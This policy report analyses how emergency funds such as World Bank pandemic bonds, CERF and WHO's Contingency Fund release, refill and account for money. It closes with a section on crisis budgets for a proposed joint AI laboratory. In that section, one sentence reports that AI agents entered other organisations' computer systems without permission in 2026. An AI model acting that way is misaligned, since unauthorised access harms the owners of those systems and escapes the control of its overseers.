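Donors paid US$107.2 million in premiums, which returned about US$1.83 per dollar, but only because of a once-in-a-century pandemic. Tacheva and colleagues cite an estimate by Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, that premiums and fees cost US$39 million a year for cover with an expected value of US$20 million. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, compared the cover to a lottery ticket, which may still have been a bad bet when bought even if it wins.

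The institute's main objection is that the World Bank didn't need insurance. Larry Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. People insure a house because they could not afford to replace it. The Bank was covering about US$430 million, and its annual disbursements had risen or fallen by more than that in eight of the previous nine years. It could have lent or given the money and borrowed to cover it.

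Kim replied that US$425 million was the most the Bank could raise at the time. Gunther Kraut of Munich Re, one of the two reinsurers that designed the bonds, said the interest reflected the risk investors took. Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re, the other reinsurer, called the bonds a first attempt and said the idea of releasing money by rules was still sound. Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven’t Paid Out* reported that Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, had argued during the Ebola outbreak that the facility filled the gap between an outbreak's first weeks and the arrival of large-scale aid.

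Chawla's account fits the 12-week wait but not the Bank's earlier promotion of the scheme. In 2017 Kim told an audience that cash would go out "with the first case" of Ebola. Either that promise or the conditions were wrong, and the Bank did not issue more of the bonds after they matured in July 2020.

The lesson for other funds depends on whether the fault lay with triggers in general or with selling the risk to investors. Olga Jonas, who spent three decades at the Bank, blames the investors. She says the conditions had to be late and complicated, or payouts would have been too likely. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, since it made the bonds harder for them to understand. He thinks it was more likely added to save money, because each extra condition makes a payout less likely and so lowers the premium. On either account, the trigger was strict because someone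 outside the Bank had to bear the loss whenever it fired. An agency that uses a trigger to release its own cash doesn't have that problem.

### Paying on a forecast

CERF's anticipatory frameworks are triggers of this second kind. For a particular hazard in a particular country, the UN agrees in advance on the forecast threshold that will release money, the amount, and the work it will fund. When a forecast crosses that threshold, agencies start work before the disaster arrives.

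By mid-November 2025 the Emergency Relief Coordinator had committed US$124.7 million in advance to 25 frameworks in 20 countries, according to CERF's (2025) briefing notes. Most of these frameworks cover droughts, floods and storms, and two cover cholera. If all 25 had been triggered in one year, they would have used nearly a third of the roughly US$400 million the fund expected to receive. Those triggered in 2025 cost US$38 million.

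The frameworks can be very fast. In Bangladesh in 2024, CERF released money 16 minutes after the flood warning and five days before the water peaked. In Guatemala, it released US$4 million on 24 July 2025 because forecasters expected too little rain from September to November. The money gave 51,000 people cash, food and help with livestock more than a month before the dry season was due.

The most basic limit of a fixed trigger is that it works only in places for which someone has written one. When Hurricane Melissa formed in October 2025, Haiti and Cuba had frameworks for tropical cyclones, which released US$4 million for Haiti on 21 October and the same amount for Cuba on 24 October. Jamaica had no framework. It also got US$4 million, but through the ordinary process, when the storm came ashore there on 28 October at Category 5, the highest strength. CERF sped up that grant with the help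 of the storm-tracking tools it had built for the other two countries.

A higher threshold reduces spending on false alarms but leaves more floods without early money. Suppose a framework for a river valley pays US$4 million whenever forecasters put the chance of a severe flood at 50% or more. Over many years this happens ten times, with an average forecast probability of 70%. If the forecasts are accurate, seven floods come and three do not, so US$12 million goes to false alarms. Raising the threshold to 80% would remove most of the false alarms, but the framework would then pay nothing early for a flood that forecasters thought 60% likely.

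The right threshold for releasing money depends on how much acting early saves. If US$4 million spent before a flood achieves as much as US$8 million spent after it, paying is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 50%. If it achieves as much as US$16 million, the chance only needs to be above 25%. A false alarm rarely wastes all the money, since a family that received cash still has it.

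CERF's briefing notes list what each framework paid for and how many people it reached, but not how often the forecast disaster happened. Donors would need that number to tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

### Which crises suit a trigger?

Fixed triggers work best when someone independent can measure the danger at once and there is a long record from which to set the threshold. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced its payout within hours because the main condition was the earthquake's magnitude. Storms, floods and droughts are nearly as suitable. Triggers also work better when the response is much the same each time, so that agencies can plan it beforehand.

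Fixed triggers are harder to set for new diseases, because their spread depends on how people behave, and the early figures come from governments that may lack tests or prefer not to know. If a trigger uses those figures, politics still affects the release of money through what governments report. For wars, there is little to measure until the fighting begins, and what people need depends on where they flee.

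The UN can accept a more sensitive trigger when the payment is small, because a mistake costs less. In 2025 CERF's cholera framework in the DRC was triggered three times, in different parts of the country, and paid US$750,000 each time. The pandemic bonds put US$45 million or more at stake on a disease in the same country, which is much of the reason their conditions were so demanding. CERF credits the cholera payments with helping to keep deaths below 0.1% of cases, though good treatment could have done that without the early money.

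Besides speeding up the release, a fixed trigger makes delay harder to hide when officials have a motive to play a crisis down. An official who is reluctant to embarrass a government or admit a mistake can delay a discretionary release for weeks without ever refusing it. Once a fixed trigger has been met, the same delay would visibly break the rules.

### Combining the two

Few funds use one method alone. WHO's grades work as a soft trigger, although WHO's own staff assign them. The Pandemic Fund has the drawbacks of both methods, because it can't release money before a WHO declaration and still needs a board vote after one.

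The Center for Global Development suggested a better approach, in which officials release money when they judge it necessary and the trigger is used to pay the fund back. The World Bank in effect did this in 2020, when it committed about US$10 billion in new funding for COVID-19 before its pandemic bonds had paid anything. The Red Cross and Red Crescent fund's insurance policy works similarly. If the trigger is slow or fails, the fund loses money but the people in the crisis still get help.

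Lawyers at Brown Rudnick proposed replacing the trigger with a vote by bondholders on whether to give up their money. That would depend on finding investors willing to vote for their own losses, and it would bring back the delay the bonds were supposed to remove.

For an agency with its own cash, the simplest combination is a trigger for a modest first payment and the agency head's judgement for everything after it. The agency head could also release money before the trigger fires, up to a lower ceiling and with a written reason, but could not block a payment once it has fired. This would have allowed a payment for Ebola in December 2018, when the deaths were all in one country. Some payments would go to false alarms, so the first payment should be small enough for the fund to afford several a year.

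## Who refills the funds, and what happens when they do not?

An official or a trigger can release only the money a fund holds, and WHO has let emergency funds run out before. At the end of 2014, its 2009 Public Health Emergency Fund held US$86,000, not enough for two of the US$50,000 grants WHO now makes for unexplained illnesses.

WHO had two small funds that lasted. The United Kingdom started one, the Rapid Response Account, with US$1.2 million. WHO had set up the other in 2002 with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity. WHO expected its offices to repay what they drew from either fund, using money from appeals or, if the donor agreed, leftover grants. The 2009 fund had no such source of new money. In its 2015 options paper, WHO called the small funds its most successful and proposed to run the new fund the same way, at about a hundred times the size.

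### Why WHO depends on gifts

WHO settled for voluntary contributions to the new fund after it consulted member states and found that there would be "significant difficulties" in agreeing on substantial extra dues. It thought that these dues, known as assessed contributions, met its principles for the fund because they come without conditions and in known amounts.

WHO did not give the governments' reasons, but they were probably similar to those for the UN Secretary-General's low spending limit, since members must pay their dues even for spending they oppose. Member states had given the Director-General so much freedom to release money that they probably wanted to keep some control over their own payments.

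Dues would not have guaranteed a full fund. The United States owes the UN about US$4 billion in dues, mostly for peacekeeping, according to The Straits Times' *US pledges new humanitarian aid to UN*.

WHO also suggested agreements under which donors would support the fund for 10 to 20 years, and an arrangement letting donors keep their money until WHO needed it. The agreements it has since signed cover much shorter periods.

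### Working out the balance

Four numbers determine how much a contingency fund holds at the end of a year:

closing balance = opening balance + contributions + repayments and returned money − releases

In 2025 donors gave WHO's fund US$10.6 million, according to WHO's *Contributions* page, and WHO released US$29.6 million. The fund entered 2026 with US$19.5 million, a WHO emergency director said in a speech reported by Cullinan (2026) in *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies as States Vote on Attacks*. The opening balance for 2025 and the money returned to the fund that year must therefore have totaled about US$38.5 million (19.5 + 29.6 − 10.6).

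The fund began 2026 with less than a fifth of WHO's target minimum balance of US$100 million. That would last about eight months at the 2025 rate of spending and less than five at the 2024 rate. A single release as large as the US$10 million that WHO provided for floods in Pakistan in 2022 would have used up more than half of that balance.

By 16 November 2026 donors had given or pledged another US$19.5 million on top of the opening balance, which happened to be the same amount. If WHO releases about US$20 million in 2026, twice its first-half figure, and gets a quarter of that back, the fund will end the year with around US$24 million. That would be an improvement, but in July WHO's mid-year update, *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026), still described the balance as "critically low".

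The fund grew slowly from the start. Donors gave US$82.7 million from 2015 to 2018, which would not have filled it even if WHO had spent nothing. Five countries gave for the first time at one early pledging event, but Devex called the overall increase slight in *WHO emergency contingency fund attracts new donors*.

When donors give less, WHO can release smaller amounts instead of turning anyone away. The 2024 contributions in this table come from WHO's review of that year, *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2025).

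| Period | Contributions | Releases | Emergencies | Average per emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US$80.0 million | US$87.8 million | 35 | US$2.5 million |
| 2024 | US$22 million | US$51.5 million | 28 | US$1.8 million |
| 2025 | US$10.6 million | US$29.6 million | 24 | US$1.2 million |
| First half of 2026 | Over US$17 million, including pledges | Over US$10 million | 12 | Over US$0.8 million |

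The falling average does not prove that WHO was rationing, because the emergencies differed from year to year, but the Ebola figures also suggest rationing. In 2022 WHO released US$10.7 million for an outbreak in Uganda, including preparations in eight nearby countries. For the much larger outbreak of 2026 it released US$3.9 million in the first two weeks, a fifth of what the fund had held in January. Matching the 2022 amount would have taken more than half of the January balance.

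### How much of the money comes back?

WHO lends most of the fund's money to its own emergency teams, which are supposed to repay it from donations. WHO reported that by 1 May 2023 the fund had recovered US$23.6 million (27%) of the US$87.8 million it released in 2022. Some accounts were still open, so the final figure may differ.

The 27% includes unspent money as well as repayments. WHO repays the fund by moving spending from the fund's account to a donor's, so a repaid loan looks the same in the accounts as money that nobody spent. In the Sudanese region of West Darfur, for example, a US$300,000 release ended with 80 cents charged to the fund. Donors may have covered the costs, or WHO may not have used the money.

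Recovery depended heavily on how much attention a crisis got. Donors responded quickly to the war in Ukraine and attached few conditions, so the fund got back 97% of the US$10.2 million it had released. By May 2023, it had recovered none of its largest release of the year, US$16.5 million for drought and hunger in the greater Horn of Africa, though WHO had not closed that account. Without Ukraine, the overall recovery rate drops to 18%.

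Longer-term totals suggest that 27% was fairly typical. WHO's *CFE*, a site marking the fund's tenth anniversary, lists US$445 million in releases and US$342 million in contributions. The contributions match what donors had given by the end of 2024. If the releases run to the same date, repayments and unspent money must have covered the US$103 million difference plus whatever was left in the fund, which was at most US$38.5 million based on the 2025 figures. The fund would then have recovered between 23% and 32% of its releases.

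The recovery rate determines how much spending each gift can support. If donors gave US$100 million once and 27% of each release were recovered, WHO could release US$100 million, then US$27 million, then about US$7 million, and so on, for a total of about US$137 million. At Ukraine's rate of 97.3%, the same gift would support about US$3.7 billion in releases. Although WHO designed the fund to be repaid and reused, donors have to replace almost three quarters of what it spends.

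### Donors who stopped giving

In 2022 donors gave WHO's fund a record US$80 million, including US$50 million from the United States. That was the only US contribution up to the end of 2025. Over the next three years, all donors together gave US$67 million.

Japan, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Sweden also gave nothing from 2023 to 2025. Together with the United States, they had provided 47% of the fund's money up to 2022. The United Kingdom returned in 2026 with US$1.3 million.

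Germany has been the largest donor by far, giving 39% of all contributions up to 2025. Germany and New Zealand each signed an agreement that guaranteed money through 2024. In 2025 Germany gave US$110,081 and New Zealand gave nothing. Multi-year agreements make a fund's income easier to predict, but they can also expire together. The Government of Canada's *Support to the Contingency Fund for Emergencies* lists Canada's current grant as C$5 million. That grant runs until March 2027.

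### The UN fund's billion-dollar target

CERF depends even more on new gifts. It mostly makes grants, so apart from its small loan element, it gets back only what agencies leave unspent. The General Assembly's target is US$1 billion a year. In December 2025, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, announced US$100 million for neglected crises, which he said was about a quarter of the fund's projected income for that year. He expected contributions to be the lowest in a decade, according to allAfrica (2025).

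CERF collects many of its pledges for the coming year at an event in December. On 9 December 2025, 40 donors promised just over US$300 million for 2026, down from US$351 million a year earlier, according to CERF's *UN calls for stepped-up commitments to global emergency fund* (2025). If later pledges add about US$50 million, as they seem to have done in 2025, CERF will receive around US$350 million for 2026, roughly a third of its target. CERF had already allocated US$435 million in 2025 by the time of the event.

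CERF can cover a shortfall by cutting its grants for neglected crises, but the agencies that lose those grants have to appeal again to the donors who had not been funding those crises.

Pledges to UNHCR, the refugee agency, are an early sign of what donors may do in 2027. On 1 December 2026 they promised it US$1.587 billion, or 22% of its target, the highest share it has ever secured at its annual conference, according to Arab News' *UNHCR gets more than $1.5 bn in pledges for 2027* (2026). But UNHCR had cut its target from US$8.5 billion to US$7.1 billion, and the amount was only slightly more than the US$1.5 billion pledged a year earlier.

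CERF's largest donors have also changed. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom gave the most in 2025, about US$70 million each. Early in 2026, according to CERF, the Netherlands had paid or pledged US$8.2 million and the United Kingdom was not among the top ten, though either could have added more later. The United States, which was not among the nine largest donors in 2025, was first at that point with US$50 million.

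### Did the United States earmark its money?

The US$50 million was a small part of a new American arrangement with OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. On 29 December 2025 the United States pledged an initial US$2 billion for 2026, which would go through OCHA instead of directly to individual UN agencies. American humanitarian funding fell to US$2.7 billion in 2025, from about US$11 billion in each of the two previous years, according to Arab News' *US pledges $2 bn for UN aid* (2025).

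Most of the money goes to country-based pooled funds, which OCHA manages for particular crises. Several donors pay into each fund, and the UN's humanitarian coordinator in the country chooses which projects to support, advised by a board of donors, agencies and aid groups. InterAction's *U.N. Humanitarian Funding Mechanisms*, a guide by an alliance of American aid organisations, lists the amounts that OCHA expected in late February 2026. Sixteen countries or regions were to receive US$1.85 billion, ranging from US$50 million each for Kenya and Mozambique to US$200 million for Sudan. CERF was to receive US$50 million, and US$200 million was for monitoring and other costs. The total is slightly more than the original pledge.

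InterAction says the agreement "does not create earmarking authority", because UN officials still make every allocation. The United States gets quarterly reports and separate sub-accounts that track its money, but no say over individual projects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026), however, describes the US$2 billion as "earmarked for only 17 countries".

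Human Rights Watch's use of the word is closer to its usual meaning, since a coordinator in Sudan cannot spend Sudan's share in Yemen. When the United States added US$1.8 billion in May 2026, Jeremy Lewin, the senior American aid official, said the money was for "places where we have a foreign policy interest" and would not go to some countries where American interests and OCHA's priorities differed. The full US$3.8 billion covers 21 countries and CERF, according to WAM's *US announces additional $1.8 billion support for UN relief programmes* (2026).

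This is still a fairly loose form of earmarking. Any donor to a country fund chooses the country, and the United States probably had more influence over projects when it paid agencies separately. But Washington's choices do not always follow UN priorities. Five of the sixteen places on the February list, with US$525 million between them, had no UN humanitarian response plan, the joint plan that these funds normally support, though some of the five have other UN appeals, such as appeals for refugees. Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia were not on the list.

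CERF is not limited to the countries on Washington's list. On 2 October 2026 it allocated US$150 million to twelve countries and territories, and another US$10 million to help people with disabilities there, according to Xinhua's *UN allocates 160 mln USD for humanitarian aid in 12 humanitarian countries* (2026). Nine of the twelve, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, were not on the February list, though Washington may have added some of them in May.

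Fletcher can therefore use CERF to help places that the United States leaves out, but only to a limited extent, because CERF's October allocation was about 4% of the American total. The other donors are, in effect, paying for the crises that Washington has passed over.

### How much control do donors regain?

When member states set up a contingency fund, they give up their vote on individual releases. Only governments that help refill the fund regain some of that control, because they can withhold money if they dislike how the agency spends it. All 194 WHO member states could take part in the decision to create its fund, but eleven contributed in 2025.

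Even donors have only crude control over how the money is used. A government that objects to a release can cut its next contribution, but the cut may come a year later, and it takes money from a future emergency without undoing the release.

Donors also do not seem to base their contributions on how well officials spend. CERF attributes its falling income to the deepest aid cuts in the humanitarian system's history, which hit agencies of every kind, and Germany's support for WHO's fund collapsed when its agreement ended. If contributions fall for reasons unrelated to performance, an agency head has little chance of winning them back by spending carefully, so donors' threat to stop paying does little to discipline officials.

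Large donors may have more influence before a release than after it. If CERF's income in 2025 was US$400 million, five governments provided about two thirds of it. An Emergency Relief Coordinator who knows this could hesitate to approve a grant that one of them would resent. Outsiders could not easily detect such caution, because it would leave no refused request or written instruction.

Donors do not have all the influence. In April 2026 Fletcher said he would refuse American money if it came with new rules that restrict abortion care and bar recipients from recognising diverse gender identities. Those rules did not apply to the US$2 billion he had already accepted. CERF's choices may also affect where donors give. *Pooled funds catalyse funding* (2026), from the Stockholm Environment Institute, found that governments often gave more to a country after CERF had supported it, though governments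 and CERF could both have been reacting to the same worsening crisis.

Donors also control WHO's fund more precisely, through the loans. By paying for Ukraine and not for the Horn of Africa, they determined which releases WHO got back, and so in effect earmarked some of the fund's money after WHO had spent it. WHO was free to spend on a neglected drought, but each time it did, it had less for the next emergency. Only unearmarked gifts made directly to the fund can offset this, and those gifts have fallen.

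Donors are also placing restrictions on a larger share of their UNHCR funding. Only 17% of the funds they pledged early for 2026 were unearmarked, roughly half the 2023 share, according to TRT World's *UN refugee agency hails record early donations amid US aid cuts* (2025).

Longer commitments would make the funds more secure but weaken donors' control. A government that promised to support WHO's fund for 20 years, as WHO proposed in 2015, could not easily cut its gift after a bad release and would have to rely on other limits, such as ceilings and audits. A grant of two or three years lets a donor reconsider fairly often, but WHO can then lose the money for reasons unrelated to how it spent the last grant.

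## How is the spending checked afterwards?

Donors and member states learn how a contingency fund was spent mostly from the agency that spent it. The people who ran the response write the first account, their superiors pass it on, and governments receive a summary months later. Auditors and outside evaluators then review some of the spending.

### From the response team to the Health Assembly

WHO opens a separate account for each emergency that draws on its Contingency Fund, to track the cost of the response. The reporting deadlines in WHO's internal manual run from that account's end date. Three weeks after that date, the fund's manager takes an interim financial report from WHO's accounting system and asks the incident manager to settle any open bills. Three months after the end date, WHO cancels any open commitments and returns unspent money to the fund. The fund's manager then draws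 up the final figures for the incident manager to confirm.

The incident manager must also write a narrative report, due within a month, on what the money paid for and what difference it made. The team therefore describes its results about two months before the final costs are available. WHO sets no penalty for a late or missing report. The report goes to the Executive Director for emergencies, who approves the larger requests and could count a missing report against the team's next request, but is not required to.

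WHO includes the fund's income and spending in its yearly financial report to the World Health Assembly. WHO's *Audited financial statements 2025* include a statement on internal control and the External Auditor's opinion, but they cover the whole organisation. The fund released US$29.6 million in 2025, about 1.4% of WHO's average annual budget for 2026–27 (US$4.2 billion over the two years), so an auditor has little reason to start with it.

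The Assembly added a closer check in 2016 by setting up an Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee (IOAC) for the Health Emergencies Programme. The committee can examine a response while WHO is still spending on it. IOAC's *Interim report on WHO's response to COVID-19* (2020) covered January to April 2020. However, it looked at the whole programme, while the fund pays for only the first months of any one response.

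### What the UN fund asks of other agencies

CERF requires more paperwork than WHO does because it pays organisations that it does not run. The table compares the two as if both funds paid on 1 March for work ending on 31 August, using the deadlines in WHO's manual and CERF's 2022 handbook.

| Date | A WHO team using WHO's fund | UNICEF using a grant from CERF |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 June | | Interim update on progress |
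| After 30 June | | Mid-year accounts, on a date set for each grant |
| 21 September | Interim financial report | |
| 30 September | Narrative report | |
| Early October | | Review meeting with the other agencies |
| 30 November | Final financial report; unspent money returns to the fund | Joint report from the country |
| 15 February | | Certified accounts up to 31 December; 75% of uncommitted money returned |
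| By 31 March | | Yearly narrative report from headquarters |
| 30 June | | Remaining unspent money returned |

The UN's senior official in the country writes the joint report for all the agencies that shared the allocation. CERF's staff send it back if sections are missing and ask for an explanation if an agency reached far fewer people than planned, then publish it. The 2010 rules required preliminary certified accounts in February and final ones in June. CERF now treats the February accounts as final and keeps June as the deadline for the last refunds.

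Agencies need consent from the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who controls CERF, to make certain budget changes. UNICEF, for example, would need it to move more than 15% of a project's direct costs from one budget category to another, or to change the project's staff costs at all. The rules are looser for the Coordinator, who can go beyond CERF's spending criteria without asking anyone.

The Coordinator's decisions are judged partly by an Advisory Group of up to 18 experts, whom the Secretary-General appoints. CERF's *Central Emergency Response Fund Advisory Group Terms of Reference*, dated June 2018, require the group to review whether allocations were timely and appropriate, how well CERF is managed, and what outside evaluators found. The group meets twice a year and can only make recommendations, which the Secretary-General passes to member states through the President of the General Assembly.

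Staff of OCHA, the Coordinator's own office, and of the agencies that receive grants cannot join the group, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But CERF's staff serve as the group's secretariat, so they prepare meetings for the group that reviews their work.

### Noting, suspending and disallowing

Member states do no more than take note of most of these reports, which means they acknowledge a report without approving or rejecting its contents. The Secretary-General reports on CERF to the General Assembly every year. In *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations* (2020), the General Assembly opened by "taking note" of that year's report, and the Secretary-General submitted the next one under the same resolution.

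Pakistan's floods of July and August 2010 show how little may follow from such a report. They affected up to 20 million people, and the Relief Coordinator released about US$42 million, CERF's largest allocation until then. The UN's rules, which Ban Ki-moon had signed three months before the floods began, normally limited allocations to US$30 million per crisis. The Assembly received its formal account in September 2011, in the United Nations' *Central Emergency Response Fund* (2011). The passage on Pakistan describes the food, shelter and clean water that the money bought but does not mention the limit.

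The Coordinator exceeded the limit by US$12 million, or 40%. Few governments would have objected, and the word "normally" left room for it, but the explanation that member states might have expected was not where they would look for it. Governments can now hear of a release sooner because CERF emails its stakeholders as soon as the Coordinator decides, though the email does not have to justify the decision.

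The Coordinator can suspend funding to an agency that misuses money or fails to report, which is a stronger check than a report that governments merely note. It is unclear whether any Coordinator has done so. The threat is least believable against the biggest recipients. In the year to June 2011, the World Food Programme received 33% of CERF's money, UNICEF 23% and the refugee agency 11%. If the Coordinator cut off the World Food Programme over missing accounts, most of the harm would fall on people who needed food.

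Neither WHO's rules for its fund nor the 2010 bulletin on CERF provides for a vote to disallow an expense, in which the governing body would rule that the agency should not have spent the money and somebody would have to repay it. The closest equivalent is the General Assembly's vote on the supplementary estimates that the Secretary-General submits after committing money to an unforeseen threat to peace. He has signed the contracts by then, so the UN would still owe the contractors if the Assembly refused to pay. The money would presumably have to come out of some other part of the UN's work.

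### What auditors and reviewers have found

The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal auditor, has pressed OCHA for better evidence on CERF for more than a decade. Seven years after CERF began making grants, OIOS (2013) recommended that OCHA set up clear performance reporting, monitoring of how agencies use the money, and a way to evaluate whether projects work, for both CERF and the country-level funds it manages.

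OCHA seems to have done more about the country funds than about CERF. According to a follow-up by the United Nations (2016), it built a mandatory web-based system for managing the country funds' grants from start to finish. Its steps for CERF included standard wording about recipients' responsibilities in the Coordinator's allocation letters.

OIOS's *Audit of the management of the Central Emergency Response Fund* (2015) rated the fund's management "partially satisfactory". It made two recommendations classed as important and none classed as critical, and OCHA has since carried out both. OIOS's *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025) covered the country funds, which receive most of the new American money. It made six important recommendations, and its summary page listed none of them as implemented, though the audit is recent.

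Some agencies did not fully repay their CERF loans. WHO borrowed US$1.4 million for Sudan in 2004 and repaid US$1.1 million. The UN Controller wrote off the other US$300,000, along with a US$100,000 loan to WHO for Chad. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) borrowed US$2,660,510 for Sudan in 2007 and still owed US$1,016,036 in 2011, according to the United Nations. The Coordinator could make an agency repay an overdue loan from its own resources. In May 2011, the Coordinator wrote to the UN's senior official in Sudan to repeat that the UN needed the money back.

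These were bad debts, with no suggestion of fraud, and together they came to less than 3% of the US$50 million loan element. They matter more as evidence of how the UN enforces its rules. The deadline was clear, the agency had its own money and there was a power to collect, but the only result by then was a reminder letter.

Recovery of unspent grant money has worked better. Agencies refunded US$17.6 million in the same twelve months, equal to about 5% of the US$342 million in new grants that the Coordinator approved. Some of the refunds came from grants dating back to 2006.

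When someone suspects fraud, the agency that received the grant investigates itself and informs OCHA. CERF's staff ask agencies at least twice a year whether they have unreported cases, and keep interested donors informed until each case closes. CERF promises these updates only to donors, so a country whose people went without the aid may not be told about the case.

Evaluations of CERF have been more favourable than the auditors' requests might suggest. The General Assembly asked for an independent review after five years. Channel Research, a Brussels consultancy, spent nine months on it and completed sixteen country case studies, and the Secretary-General described the result as largely positive. OCHA managed the evaluation, but the UN's procurement staff chose the consultancy. Smaller country reviews in Chad, Mauritania and Sri Lanka found that CERF had improved coordination between agencies.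 The reviewers also complained that its criteria for life-saving aid were unclear and that its loans were of limited use. A later review, summarised in CERF (2021), examined how agencies treated the Coordinator's priority areas in seven countries and found that their technical capacity was mixed.

It is harder to find out what the money achieved. In August 2010 CERF gave the Food and Agriculture Organization US$4.7 million to fight locusts in Madagascar. The Secretary-General told the Assembly that the crops saved were worth at least 28 times the cost, which would be more than US$130 million. That figure depends on an estimate of how much the locusts would have eaten, and the agency that ran the campaign had a strong incentive to choose a high one. The Secretary-General gave no range for the figure. It may still be right, because locust control can cost far less than a lost harvest.

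The CERF Advisory Group's *Recommendations and Conclusions* (2025) show that, nearly twenty years after CERF made its first grant, members were still telling its country teams that they needed "sharper evidence of impact".

### Reports that also ask for money

The people who write reports to account for past spending often also write them to raise more money. WHO asks incident managers to include high-resolution photographs and human-interest stories in their narrative reports. Staff use this material to produce the fund's annual report, and one stated purpose of that report is to make "a compelling case to provide further funding". In its update for the first half of 2026, WHO reports what the fund released and then appeals for more money.

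Incident managers have a reason to leave out failures such as laboratory equipment that arrived late or a clinic that nobody used, because they may need the fund again and donors who like the story may repay the loan. The editors in Geneva then choose the stories that make the best case. Even if every sentence in the published report were true, readers would not know how often things went wrong.

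WHO's financial reports are more reliable than its narrative reports because the fund's manager takes the numbers straight from the accounting system. To make the narratives equally reliable, WHO could have someone outside the response team write them and leave photographs to its press office.

CERF has the same conflict, with a few more safeguards. It can use country reports in its publicity, so it warns agencies to be accurate. Before writing the report, the agencies meet to discuss what worked and what did not. CERF tells them not to use the meeting to assign blame, which probably makes people franker but also means that nobody is held responsible for failures.

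Under its terms, the Advisory Group both examines CERF's performance and recommends how much money the fund needs. At the December 2025 meeting, members discussed content creators, private donors and better "impact stories", and Tom Fletcher, the Coordinator, asked them to champion CERF at home. Because the group's membership was changing, the meeting ended with a proposal to hold another detailed session on how CERF makes its decisions at the next meeting. The group has also praised CERF in similar words in different years. In 2011 it recognised "continuing improvements" in CERF's performance and management, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 July 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014) conveyed the group's appreciation for "ongoing improvements" in both.

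Donors can also review the agencies themselves. In 2011 the United Kingdom reviewed the international bodies it funded, judged CERF favourably and gave it £20 million on top of its usual £40 million. This is a rare clear case of a government paying more because an agency had performed well.

### Can checks afterwards replace limits beforehand?

Governments that let an official spend without prior approval can protect themselves by limiting the official's freedom in advance, with ceilings and lists of permitted uses, or by inspecting the spending later and punishing abuse. According to one argument about delegation, these are substitutes, so a government confident in its auditors can set a higher ceiling.

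A little arithmetic shows the logic. Say an official would gain 5 cents' worth of favour for every dollar sent to the wrong place. If the auditors caught the official, he or she would lose a job and pension worth US$500,000. Cheating does not pay as long as

gain per dollar × ceiling < chance of getting caught × penalty

With a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is US$100,000, so any ceiling below US$2 million deters the official from misusing the fund. If better audits raise the chance to 40%, the ceiling can rise to US$4 million. If the penalty is zero, even a thorough audit deters nobody, but the ceiling still limits the loss.

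These funds are uncomfortably close to that last case. WHO attaches no penalty to a missing report, and neither fund's rules set a sanction for an official who releases money unwisely, although ordinary staff discipline would cover theft. The argument also assumes that the danger is dishonesty, but WHO's main mistake in the spring of 2014 was to underestimate Ebola, and a threat of punishment would not have corrected that.

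Funds with stricter limits on spending also tend to have more checks afterwards, so they do not seem to have been designed to trade one protection for the other. CERF has more limits and more checks than WHO's fund. The Secretary-General has a low ceiling for peace and security and must still report every commitment, while the High Commissioner for Refugees has looser limits and lighter checks. The amount of both kinds of control seems to depend on how far contributors trust the arrangement and on whether the official is paying their own staff or someone else's.

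When governments negotiated WHO's fund in 2015, they set no ceiling for a single emergency, and several pressed for accounts and financial reporting. This gives some support to the argument that reporting can replace a ceiling. If that was their intention, it is hard to tell whether it has worked, because a shortage of money would explain WHO's modest releases at least as well as the prospect of an annual report would.

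Later checks work best as a substitute for prior approval in CERF's urgent loans, which fall due immediately, without a vote, if the paperwork is late. Collecting the money can still take years, as it did with the UNDP debt.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent federation has come closest to explicitly tying freedom to spend to reporting afterwards, by setting a lower spending ceiling for national societies that report late. Those societies can still get help in a disaster, so the federation can apply the penalty without abandoning anyone. The rule is new, and it is not yet clear whether reports now arrive on time.

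## What would the director of a joint AI laboratory have to pay for in a crisis?

WHO used earlier epidemics to estimate how large its contingency fund should be. Nobody can do that for a joint AI laboratory, where several states would build or study the most capable AI systems, because there doesn't seem to be one yet. The proposals for such a laboratory give some idea of who would be in charge in a crisis. For the costs, the best evidence is what AI companies did in 2026 after their AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites.)

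### Who would be in charge?

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a European proposal, gives the director the clearest role. It is named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. An Executive Director would run the AI laboratory, choose the other senior managers and report every quarter to a board of government representatives, which could replace the director. The board would decide strategy and leave daily operations alone. The director could therefore probably stop one training run without the board's approval. Halting all training for a month looks more like a strategic decision, but the proposal does not settle whether it is.

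To prepare for decisions under pressure, Petropoulos and colleagues suggested setting triggers in advance for changes in how the laboratory is run. For example, it might have to tighten security and vet its staff more closely if its systems became useful for weapons as well as civilian work. The triggers would not release any money. The budget is €30–35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres, and neither the governance chapter nor the funding chapter includes a crisis reserve.

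Forethought, a research group, prefers the model of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a private American company managed the network while member states voted on the main decisions. Approving a budget or contract took the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. This prevented the Europeans from blocking spending permanently, but 60 days is a long wait in a crisis, nearly as long as WHO waited for usable Ebola money in 2014.

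Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for such a project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine countries would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority. The draft does not list emergency spending as a major decision, so the United States could presumably approve it alone. That would be quick, but the other members would have little say over money they had helped provide.

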